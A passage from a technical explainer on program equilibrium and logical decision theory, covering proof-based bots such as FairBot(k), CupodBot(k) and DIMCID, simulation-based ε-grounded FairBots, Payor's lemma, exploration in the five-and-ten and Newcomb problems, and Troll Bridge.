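The outcome of FairBot(k) against CupodBot(k) also seems undecided. CupodBot(k) cooperates only if its search fails, so to cooperate, FairBot(k) would have to prove that the search fails. Critch and colleagues conjectured that, for large k, FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates, but could not prove it.

They considered the argument that, because exchanging C and D in FairBot(k)'s code gives CupodBot(k), perhaps the two always take opposite actions against each other. They judged that this symmetry argument "isn't quite valid", because exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If a system represents C by 0 and D by 1, for instance, a sentence about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than its mirror image about defection. The shorter proof could then fit within k symbols while the longer one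 did not.

Duclaux and colleagues designed a proof system that removes this difference. It adds two symbols to PA, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols in this axiom also gives an axiom, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Sentences in arithmetic refer to a program by its code number, and a plain number does not change when one swaps the action symbols, so Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a name that contains those symbols. The swap then turns FairBot(k)'s name into CupodBot(k)'s and vice versa.

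The rest of the argument is short.

1. FairBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with FairBot(k)".
2. The mirror image of this sentence is "FairBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is exactly the sentence CupodBot(k) tries to prove.
3. Each sentence has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the other does, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, FairBot(k) would cooperate and CupodBot(k) would defect. But FairBot(k) would then have found a proof of a false sentence, which is impossible.
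5. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot(k) defects and CupodBot(k) cooperates.

At every budget k, CupodBot(k) cooperates and FairBot(k) defects, so FairBot(k) gets 3 and CupodBot(k) gets 0. This result can be proved where others are stuck because its proof never requires proving, inside the system, that a search fails. The pairing is also a less contrived example than AntiBot of a search failure that cannot be proved within the budget. FairBot(k) finds no proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates, so any such proof must have more than k symbols.

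The result is for this particular proof system. In a system that treats the two actions differently, the conjecture would need another argument.

### DIMCID and an exercise with the wrong answer

Critch and colleagues also introduced DIMCID(k), for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", which is the same rule Critch described for IndignationBot. They set its game against CooperateBot as an easy exercise, with the answer that both cooperate. This answer seems correct, because CooperateBot never defects.

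Duclaux and colleagues prove that when the budget is large, DIMCID(k) defects against every program, including CooperateBot, so the answer is wrong in that case. The bounded Löb theorem applies as it does to IndignationBot, and the argument does not depend on what the opponent does. The proof that DIMCID(k) finds is therefore spurious too.

Critch had already reported in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that IndignationBot with limited proofs defects against CooperateBot "and everyone else". The answer to the 2022 exercise, which he helped set, therefore conflicts with his earlier result.

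The correction also settles another of the open problems, which is what happens when FairBot(k) meets DIMCID(k). When the budget is large, DIMCID(k) defects against every opponent, including FairBot(k). No proof that DIMCID(k) cooperates then exists, so FairBot(k) defects too. Critch and colleagues had thought that one program's proof search might succeed while the other's failed, but they did not know which. DIMCID(k)'s search is the one that succeeds.

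### What the proof checker does and doesn't establish

The paper by Duclaux and colleagues is a recent preprint, so few other specialists have had time to examine it. But Lean's kernel has checked all the outcomes, including the conditional form of the nine undecided ones. The proofs have no missing steps and use only Lean's three standard axioms. A wrong answer like the one in the DIMCID exercise is therefore much less likely, as long as the definitions describe the intended programs and proofs.

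The Lean kernel has verified that if FairBot(k) proves that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates, then the system has a correspondingly short proof of consistency. The claim that nobody knows whether such a proof exists is a judgement about the research literature, which the kernel does not check. If a logician already has an answer, or finds one, some of the nine conditional results might become unconditional without any change to the Lean code that proves them.

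## Does cooperation survive when programs act at random?

FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent does, and a little random behaviour can make that proof impossible. Suppose two FairBots have a fault that gives each a 1% chance of defecting whenever it is about to cooperate. Neither is then certain to cooperate, so a system that proves only truths cannot prove that either will. Both proof searches fail, and both programs defect on every run. With the payoffs used earlier, the 1% fault lowers each player's average payoff from 2 to 1.

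One way to avoid this is to have each program simulate the other instead of searching for a proof, using random choice to keep the simulations from going on forever. Another is to have each program still search for a proof, but a proof that its opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability.

### Simulating the opponent

Two programs that simulate each other and copy the other's move never finish running. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a remedy in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). His ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

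When two of these programs play each other, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But at each level the program has a chance ε of cooperating at once, without starting another simulation. The chance of at least n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the process ends with probability one. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when ε is 0.01.

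The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on up to the top. Both players therefore cooperate on every run, however small ε is. The random choices affect only how long the programs take.

*Robust program equilibrium* compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The ε-grounded FairBot does much the same within a single game, using nested simulations instead of rounds. Oesterheld shows that one can convert other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, if they respond only to the opponent's last move.

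Filan (2026) suggested in a podcast interview with Oesterheld, *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that having the programs repeatedly simulate each other was wasteful. The proof that two FairBots cooperate has a fixed length, whereas the simulations take longer as ε gets smaller. Oesterheld agreed but said that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the depth at random and work out the result without running every level. Even without this shortcut, 99 simulations of a fast program are easy to run, while FairBot(k)'s exhaustive search is infeasible. Simulation also works on programs that are hard to prove anything about, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives a large neural network as an example.

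### What the random cooperation costs

Suppose that an opponent cooperates with probability p against the ε-grounded FairBot. The simulation uses fresh random numbers, so the simulated action is a separate draw with the same probability p. The ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability

q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

In the game used here, a player starts from 1, gains 2 if the other player cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

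1 + 2q − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below ½, the opponent's expected payoff increases with p, so the opponent does best to cooperate every time and get 2. If ε is above ½, the program cooperates so often regardless of what the opponent does that the opponent does better to defect. The limit depends on the payoffs. It is ⅔ in a game Oesterheld later used, where cooperating gives the other player 3 instead of 2.

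Against a program that always defects, the ε-grounded FairBot still cooperates with probability ε. It gets an average payoff of 1 − ε, while the defector gets 1 + 2ε. FairBot would get 1 against the same opponent. The defector can therefore exploit the ε-grounded FairBot, though only slightly if ε is small. With ε at 0.01, the ε-grounded FairBot gets 0.99 and the defector gets 1.02.

A very small ε has another disadvantage when programs make mistakes. Suppose again that a program about to cooperate defects instead with probability δ, and that this also happens in simulations. Let c be the probability that each of two ε-grounded FairBots cooperates with the other. Then c = (1 − δ)(ε + (1 − ε)c), which gives

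c = (1 − δ)ε / (ε + δ − εδ).

If ε and δ are both 0.01, the programs cooperate only about 50% of the time. A typical run passes through dozens of levels of simulation, and a mistake at any level spreads upwards because each program copies the one below. Raising ε to 0.1 raises cooperation to about 91%, but it also raises the payoff of a program that always defects from 1.02 to 1.2. With a 1% error rate, simulation therefore preserves cooperation far better than ordinary FairBots do, but only if ε is well above that rate.

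The ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, behaviour that Barasz and colleagues considered a fault in FairBot. When Filan raised this, Oesterheld answered that it is not obviously a mistake if a strategic person wrote the opponent's program. That person might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. Anyone who exploited CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation. Filan objected that most things in the world, such as water bottles, are not agents and should not be cooperated with, so one would need to work out which objects have a strategy behind them.

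### When a simulating program meets a proving one

Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the ε-grounded FairBot and FairBot cooperate, even though the ε-grounded FairBot acts at random, which might seem to prevent FairBot from proving that its opponent cooperates. Let P be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever random numbers it draws".

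1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this from FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot. It either cooperates at once or copies FairBot. PA can prove this too.
3. Together these give ⊢ □P → P, and Löb's theorem gives ⊢ P.
4. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates as well.

Oesterheld reasons about a random program in PA by treating it as a deterministic program with an extra input, an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/1,024, for example, the program cooperates at once when the first ten bits are all 0. The proof needs to consider only two cases, strings that begin with ten zeros and strings that don't, and the program cooperates in both. So a program that chooses at random can still be proved to cooperate, unless it has some chance of actually defecting, as with the 1% fault.

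PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is any higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

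For a suitable θ, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate, and each such pair is a program equilibrium. Programmers who want robust cooperation therefore don't have to agree in advance on whether their programs will use simulation or proof. The result mostly doesn't account for limits on proof length.

### More than two players

The obvious extension to three players, in which each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, usually fails. Each simulation can start two more, so when ε is below ½ the number of simulations tends to grow faster than random stopping can reduce it. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer show that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε). With ε at 0.01, about 99% of runs would never end.

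A program could instead pick one of the other players at random and copy that player's simulated action. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting punishes everyone. It fails in a game where punishment must target the player who defected. Suppose player 1 can punish player 2 or player 3 only by taking money from one and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 1 cannot tell whether it was an unprovoked attack or a response to an earlier defection by player 3.

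Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by having each program fix at the start how many rounds to simulate. Each program takes a sequence of random numbers and simulates as many rounds as there are entries before the first one below ε. If the first entry is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player, including itself, at every earlier round, giving them copies of the sequence with some of the first entries removed. The simulated programs then have fewer rounds to simulate, so the process ends. The program also has access to the whole history of play, including who defected first.

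The results depend on whether all the programs see the same random sequence. If they do, such programs can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit that player to. This is essentially Tennenholtz's result, but it doesn't require identical source files. It holds because the programs are in effect playing a repeated game, where cooperation is much easier to sustain. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows the same equivalence for agents that watch a simulation of their own situation together before they act. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with depth, but most are duplicates. If results are stored, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε. Otherwise, it is infinite for small ε, although every run ends with probability one.

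If each program has a private random sequence, some of these equilibria disappear. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives an example in which three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- A lone defector gets 14 and the other two get nothing.
- If two of the pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Suppose that all three programs normally cooperate, and that pirate 1 switches to a program that defects with probability ¾. She can arrange for this program to defect in either all or none of the rounds that another pirate simulates. Each of the others then notices with a probability of at most ¾. They use separate random numbers, so they both notice with a probability of at most ¾ × ¾ = 9/16, and it takes two pirates to punish her with lawyers. Her average payoff is at least

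(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (¾ × 14 + ¼ × 10) = 10.75.

This is more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. Punishing her by defecting doesn't work either, because she would still get about 10.66. With a shared sequence, the other two would notice at the same time and could punish her together.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with private randomness, no program in a broad class of simulating programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. They do not know exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain in general. But private randomness is enough in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the players' actions. In these games, the programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could limit that player to. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here qualifies, because cooperating always lowers a player's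 own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

Simulating the opponent more than once sometimes helps. Suppose that player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money when the simulated player is fair, player 2 can profit by being greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money with probability ¾, and player 2 gets ¾ × $3 = $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 simulates player 2 twice and requires both results to be fair, being greedy a quarter of the time earns player 2 only about $1.69 on average, and player 2 does best by always being fair. Simulating twice is safe when player 2 submits a program that is always fair, because that program starts no simulations of its own.

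### Proving that an opponent probably cooperates

The other approach keeps proof search but changes the sentence that the program tries to prove. The derivation here combines Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem with Oesterheld's way of representing random programs, and does not come from a published source.

FairBot(k, d) searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent has at least a 1 − d probability of cooperating with it. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability 1 − d. Otherwise it defects. The number d might be an error rate that the programmer cannot remove. A program that uses n random bits cooperates with probability at least 1 − d exactly when it cooperates on at least (1 − d) × 2ⁿ of the 2ⁿ possible bit strings. This condition is a statement of arithmetic with a fixed truth value, even though the program's action varies from run to run.

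1. Let P(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k, d) cooperates with its copy with probability at least 1 − d".
2. The search for a proof involves no random choice. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the program finds it on every run and cooperates with probability 1 − d, which makes P(k) true. PA can prove this from the code, for all k at once.
3. This is the assumption of the bounded Löb theorem. So PA proves P(k) for every k above some threshold, and for large enough k the proof fits within the budget.
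4. Both programs find the proof, and each cooperates with probability 1 − d.

Each player's average payoff is 2 − d. With a 1% fault, this is 1.99, compared with 1 for two ordinary FairBots and about 1.5 for two ε-grounded FairBots with ε = 0.01.

The guarantee against exploitation becomes weaker. FairBot(k, d) sometimes cooperates while its opponent defects, but if the two programs draw their random numbers independently, this happens in at most a fraction d(1 − d) of runs. It is also never more likely to cooperate than its opponent, so its average payoff never falls below the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The ε-grounded FairBot lacks this protection.

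Two copies still form a program equilibrium when k is large. To get any cooperation, an opponent must cooperate with probability at least 1 − d, and it then gets at most 2 − d. Otherwise it gets at most 1. An opponent has no reason to cooperate more often than necessary, since one that always cooperates gets only 2 − 2d.

Programs with different values of d do badly together. Suppose one uses d = 0.01 and the other d = 0.02. The first requires a proof that the second cooperates with probability at least 99%, but the second never cooperates with probability above 98%. There is no such proof, so the first defects. The second then has no proof of cooperation either, so it defects too. Both get a payoff of 1, although each would cooperate at least 98% of the time if it found the proof it requires.

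A programmer could avoid this by making the program require a lower probability of cooperation than it offers. Each program cooperates with probability r once it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least t. Two such programs with large enough budgets cooperate if each one's r is at least as high as the other's t. For example, programs with r values of 98% and 99% would cooperate if both required only 95%. The proof applies Löb's argument to both statements together, as with two FairBots that have different code.

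The other player can exploit this tolerance. If both programs have r = 0.99 and t = 0.95, each player gets 1.99 on average. A player who switches to a program that cooperates exactly 95% of the time still meets the requirement and gets 1 + 2 × 0.99 − 0.95 = 2.03. The original pair is therefore not a program equilibrium. It seems that a threshold can allow for differences between programs only if opponents gain by cooperating slightly less.

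### Payor's lemma

These programs still need a proof, even though it is about a probability. An agent that has only strong evidence about its opponent cannot use the argument, and Löb's theorem is hard to adapt to such agents. A more promising starting point is a lemma by James Payor, which leads to cooperation by a shorter route. In the notation used earlier, it states that

if ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then ⊢ P.

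The assumption is that P follows from the provability of "if P is provable, then P". The proof is short.

1. ⊢ P → (□P → P), because anything implies a sentence that is already true.
2. Facts (a) and (b) about the provability box turn this into ⊢ □P → □(□P → P).
3. Together with the assumption, this gives ⊢ □P → P.
4. Fact (a) then gives ⊢ □(□P → P).
5. By the assumption again, ⊢ P.

The proof needs neither the self-referential sentence Ψ nor fact (c), both of which the proof of Löb's theorem uses.

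Critch applies the lemma to groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let E be the sentence "everyone cooperates". Each agent cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. If all the agents follow this rule, □(□E → E) implies that each of them cooperates, which is E. By Payor's lemma, ⊢ E. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, □E → E means "the group is trustworthy". The agents cooperate because they can verify that the group is trustworthy, which it is because they all follow this rule.

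Critch counts about six lines of logic for this proof, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. But the agents in this proof check a different condition from FairBot's. FairBot's code gives □P → P, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem, not of Payor's lemma. So the lemma doesn't give a shorter proof that two ordinary FairBots cooperate, and using it requires agents designed to meet its assumption.

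### From proof to strong belief

Researchers at MIRI turned from agents that prove things about one another to agents that predict one another. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* reports that this change partly removed the obstacle to self-trust, but also removed the cooperation that Löb's theorem had made possible. An early replacement, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher (by ε) than it expects its opponent to. NicerBot is not a best response to itself, because an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε already gets certain cooperation in return, for an expected payoff of 2 + ε instead of the 2 it would get by always cooperating.

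The post proposes a better program, ProbabilisticFairBot, which receives a random sample of what its opponent will do and copies it. It cooperates with itself and is never more likely to cooperate than its opponent is. However, its predictions come from an imaginary device that is always accurate. A commenter pointed out that real agents would have to make the predictions themselves and check that their opponents were using the same scheme. To do that they might need a Löb-style proof, in which case they could simply use the proof to cooperate.

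In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski tries to replace proof with belief directly. In place of □P he uses B(P), which means the agent gives P a probability above some threshold c. Löb's theorem fails for such beliefs. Its proof relies on fact (b), which has no exact counterpart for them. If an agent's probabilities for P → Q and for P are both above c, its probability for Q is only guaranteed to be above 2c − 1. When c is 0.9, this bound is 0.8, so Q may fall short of the threshold. Each further step of this kind may lower the bound by another 0.1, until it reaches 0.

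Payor's proof uses fact (b) only once, at step 2, and there the implication is a logical truth and not just a likely one. If P certainly implies Q, then Q is at least as probable as P, and no probability is lost. Demski therefore needs only two rules:

- If ⊢ P, then PA or whatever system the agent uses also proves that P has probability 1.
- If ⊢ P → Q, then the system also proves that Q is at least as probable as P.

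With these rules, the five steps work for B as they did for the box. The derivation is correct, but it is less clear that any sensible way of assigning probabilities obeys the rules. An agent that gives every sentence probability 1 obeys them, but such an assignment is useless. Demski left open whether the rules remain consistent when combined with other ordinary laws of probability, such as giving probability 0 to any sentence the system refutes. The difficulty is that some of the system's sentences refer to their own probabilities, such as "this sentence has a probability below ½".

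Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, claimed to have settled the matter. He used a logic that Paul Christiano and others had designed for sentences about their own probability and had shown to be consistent. In his version the agents may have different thresholds. If the probability that the group is trustworthy exceeds the highest threshold, it exceeds all the others too, and everyone cooperates. Differences like those in d, which made two FairBots defect, would therefore be harmless here.

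Demski objected that Kumar wrongly treats having probability 1 as the same thing as being provable. In Christiano's logic, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below 1" must have probability 1, so it is false, and the system does not prove it. Kumar's derivation of both rules depends on inferring provability from probability 1. Kumar later added a note that the framing was "somewhat confused", though he stood by some of the intuitions. The reference entry *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes a probabilistic version only as a possibility.

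Even a repaired proof might establish less than it seems to. A commenter on Kumar's post considered agents that cooperate only with some probability once their condition for cooperating is met. If three agents are each more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, the probability that all three do is above zero, and the lemma would assign the joint outcome at least that probability. Demski replied that such a conclusion is about the agents' beliefs. If PA proves only truths, a proof in PA that everyone cooperates means that they will. But a proof that the agents think cooperation is likely shows that it is likely only if their probabilities are accurate. Kumar adds that no computer could calculate the probabilities his argument uses, so the repaired proof would still be about idealised agents.

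## Does a random choice give an agent usable counterfactuals?

A 1% chance of defecting by accident was enough to stop two FairBots from cooperating. But a small chance of taking each action at random might help an agent that compares its own actions. Such an agent has to work out what would follow from actions it won't take. If it has some chance of taking each one, this becomes an ordinary question about probabilities.

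### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies a version of this agent that compares its actions using proofs. For each action, it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves the action would bring. An oracle tells it what PA proves, so the search always ends.

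PA easily proves that taking the $5 gives a payoff of 5 and that taking the $10 gives a payoff of 10. But suppose the agent tries the payoff 5 first for the $5 and the payoff 0 first for the $10. Let F be the sentence "the agent takes the $5".

1. Suppose that PA proves F.
2. The agent takes only one of the two, so PA also proves that it does not take the $10.
3. PA therefore proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because a conditional with a false first half is true.
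4. The agent tries 0 first for the $10, so it records 0. For the $5 it records 5, which is the first payoff it tries there and which PA proves from the environment's code.
5. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5, which is what F says.
6. PA can follow steps 1 to 5, so ⊢ □F → F. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ F.
7. PA proves only truths, so the agent does take the $5.

The proof that the $10 brings nothing is therefore spurious.

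The forum post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for these agents. It describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by someone else and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. A spurious proof passes this check, so a malicious supplier can lead the agent to a bad action using only valid proofs.

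### Search order and proof limits

Step 4 depends on the order in which the agent tries payoffs. Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the agent's choice for every order. With two actions and no ties, the agent takes the worse action exactly when the first payoff it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's real payoff and the first payoff it tries for the worse action.

| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | The agent takes |
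|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 5 | 7 | $10 |
| 0 | 3 | $10 |

In the bottom row, the Löbian argument leads the agent to the right choice, but through a spurious proof. PA proves that the agent does not take the $5, and hence that taking it would bring 0.

The order of search guarantees the best action, whatever the real payoffs are, only if the agent starts each search with a payoff at least as high as any it could get. If PA then proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record an enormous payoff for that action. An action with such a record would win the comparison, so the agent would take an action that PA had proved it does not take. PA proves only truths, so this never happens, and all the records are correct. Trying high payoffs first did not help with the program that always outputs Low, because there the procedure was assessing a different program, and nothing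 it proved could change that program's output.

Vladimir Nesov's earlier patch has the same effect. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Forum contributors call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. Under this rule, a proof that the agent takes the $5 would make it take the $10, so there is no such proof. The agent remains deterministic. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that it is easy to build a deterministic machine that receives a prediction of its output and outputs the opposite.

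Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its own code would keep the rule.

A limit on proof length does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the agent searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, with the same order of payoffs. If F has a proof of at most k/2 symbols, a few more lines turn it into a proof that taking the $10 brings 0, which fits within the limit for large k. The agent would then take the $5, making F true. Critch's bounded theorem now replaces Löb's, as it did for IndignationBot, so the agent takes the $5 when k is large enough.

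The agent does better if it goes through proofs from shortest to longest and records the first payoff it finds for each action. The genuine proof about the $10 is presumably shorter than the spurious one, because it needs only a few lines about the environment's code, while the spurious one has to include the whole Löbian argument. If so, step 4 fails and the agent takes the $10. In a complicated environment, however, the genuine proof could be longer.

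The chicken rule also has to change when proof length is limited. Suppose the agent looks for payoffs in proofs of up to k symbols, and the genuine proof about the $10 has c symbols. A spurious proof that the $10 brings 0, combined with the genuine one, shows that the agent doesn't take the $10. The combined proof has at most slightly more than k + c symbols. The rule excludes the spurious proof only if it covers proofs of that length, so the agent must search for longer proofs about its own action than about payoffs.

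### Letting a quantum coin choose

Exploration removes the certainty that step 2 depends on. Suppose the agent has a device that measures a quantum event and displays a whole number from 1 to 200, each equally likely. The agent takes the $5 if the number is 1 and the $10 if it is 2. On any other number, it acts on its reasoning.

Suppose that its reasoning recommends the $5. It then takes the $10 on only one number in 200, but it gets 10 when it does. The expected payoff given an action is the part of the average payoff that comes from cases where the agent takes the action, divided by the probability of those cases:

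- for the $10: (1/200 × 10) ÷ (1/200) = 10
- for the $5: (199/200 × 5) ÷ (199/200) = 5

If its reasoning recommends the $10 instead, the two probabilities swap but the expected payoffs are still 10 and 5. The agent can therefore see that the $10 is better without knowing what it will decide. If it had no device and was certain to take the $5, it would have to calculate 0 ÷ 0 to find the expected payoff of taking the $10.

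The Löbian argument also fails. Even if PA proved that the agent's reasoning recommends the $5, it would not follow that the agent never takes the $10, because the code makes it take the $10 when the device displays 2. It then gets 10, so the sentence "whatever the device displays, if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is false, and PA doesn't prove it.

This lowers the agent's average payoff only slightly, from $10 to $9.975, because it takes the $5 once in 200 times. One suggestion in the forum discussions avoids this loss by having the agent only imagine, for the purpose of its proofs, that it has a small probability p of acting at random. The agent then works out what its expected payoffs approach as p shrinks to zero.

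An agent that estimates its payoffs instead of proving them also needs good estimation methods to agree with each other about what follows from an action, even when the agent does not take it. *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* gives a sufficient condition for this agreement.

### Quantum and pseudo-random choice

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number into a sequence that looks random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes unpredictable outcomes from outcomes that occur by chance. Pseudo-random numbers are unpredictable to most observers, but each one follows mathematically from the starting number.

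If an agent that reasons by proof knows the generator's code and starting number, PA proves what the generator outputs this time. If the output is 57, for example, PA proves that the agent will follow its reasoning, and the five-and-ten argument works as before. An agent with an oracle gains nothing from such a generator.

The generator might help an agent with a limited proof budget. If every proof of the generator's output is longer than that budget, the agent can't prove that exploration won't make it take the $10, so it can't prove that it won't take the $10. This protection ends once the agent can predict the generator, whether through a larger budget or a shortcut in the generator's arithmetic. A quantum device doesn't have this weakness because, on the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the agent's code and the prior state of the world don't determine the result.

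On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. The question "what would happen if the agent took the $10?" then has a factual answer, because in some branches the agent does take it and gets 10. The agent can consider those branches instead of imagining a world that doesn't exist. The calculation stays the same, except that branch weights replace probabilities.

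The agent still runs the same deterministic program in every one of those branches, so it recommends the same action in all of them, except in rare cases where a quantum accident corrupts the hardware. The branches therefore provide no evidence about what happens when a working agent considers the same facts and decides differently.

### Newcomb's problem with a hidden coin

Exploration shows the agent what happens when a random device makes it take an action. The agent needs to know what would happen if it decided to take that action, which may be different. Suppose a company has each of its driverless cars drive boldly on one randomly chosen day in 200. The trial might go well because other drivers expect the cars to be cautious. If the company then made all its cars drive boldly every day, other drivers would come to expect bold driving and might react differently.

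Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty clearly. A closed box contains $1,000,000 or nothing, and a second box contains $1,000. The predictor knows what the agent's reasoning will recommend but can't foresee the quantum device's output. It puts the $1,000,000 in the closed box if and only if the agent's reasoning recommends taking that box alone. As before, the device produces one of 200 numbers. One number makes the agent take only the closed box, and another makes it take both.

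| Reasoning recommends | Closed box | Expected payoff given one box | Expected payoff given both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever the agent's reasoning recommends, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. So the agent settles on both boxes and gets $995 on average. If it had kept to one box, it would have averaged $1,000,005.

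Causal decision theorists would say that exploration has given the right answer, because the predictor has already acted. The device works like a randomised trial, which measures the effect of an act separately from whatever usually leads people to perform it. The example is therefore an objection to exploration only for those who think a rational agent takes one box, as most supporters of updateless decision theory do.

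The result also requires a predictor that almost never foresees the device's choice. Suppose the predictor foresees that choice with probability c and otherwise responds to the recommendation as before. If the agent's reasoning recommends both boxes, the expected payoff is c × $1,000,000 given one box and $1,000 given both. If the reasoning recommends one box, the expected payoff is $1,000,000 given one box and $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000 given both. In either case, one box is better when c is above one in a thousand.

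A pseudo-random generator that the predictor can run would therefore lead the agent to take one box. But if the agent can also predict the generator, it faces the five-and-ten problem again. The agent needs exploration that the predictor can foresee but the agent can't. If the agent reasons better than the predictor, no generator meets both requirements.

*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* reports that ordinary exploration makes the agent take both boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem of this type. It proposes predictable exploration instead, although its author later added a note that the article has major flaws. Another proposal from the same discussions lets an early, weaker stage of the agent's reasoning decide when to explore, since a weak predictor could reproduce that stage. But at later stages the agent then knows which action it won't take, so the original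 difficulty returns.

This affects Kosoy's point that AIXI would learn to take one box if it faced the problem many times. A learner that takes only the closed box will find it full only if the predictor foresees at least some of those trials. Kosoy's own theory, infra-Bayesianism, approaches the problem without exploration. She told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves" Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes. It gives the agent a hypothesis that assigns an infinite payoff to any case in which the prediction is wrong. The agent judges each policy by its worst case, so those cases never count. It compares only the correctly predicted outcomes, which are $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both. Benson-Tilsen's agent protects itself in a similar way when it tries an enormous payoff first.

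### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a decision problem in which exploring agents and agents that use probabilities still go wrong because of a Löbian argument. An agent can cross a bridge or stay. The payoff is 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this only if PA is inconsistent.

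Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays if it finds no proof about crossing. Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves B and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves a better payoff for crossing.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for an action that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
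4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So ⊢ □B → B, and by Löb's theorem ⊢ B.

The agent doesn't cross, although the bridge would have held if PA is consistent. Demski doesn't blame it for staying, because an agent that relies on proofs can't prove its own logic consistent. He objects to its reasoning, which makes it certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

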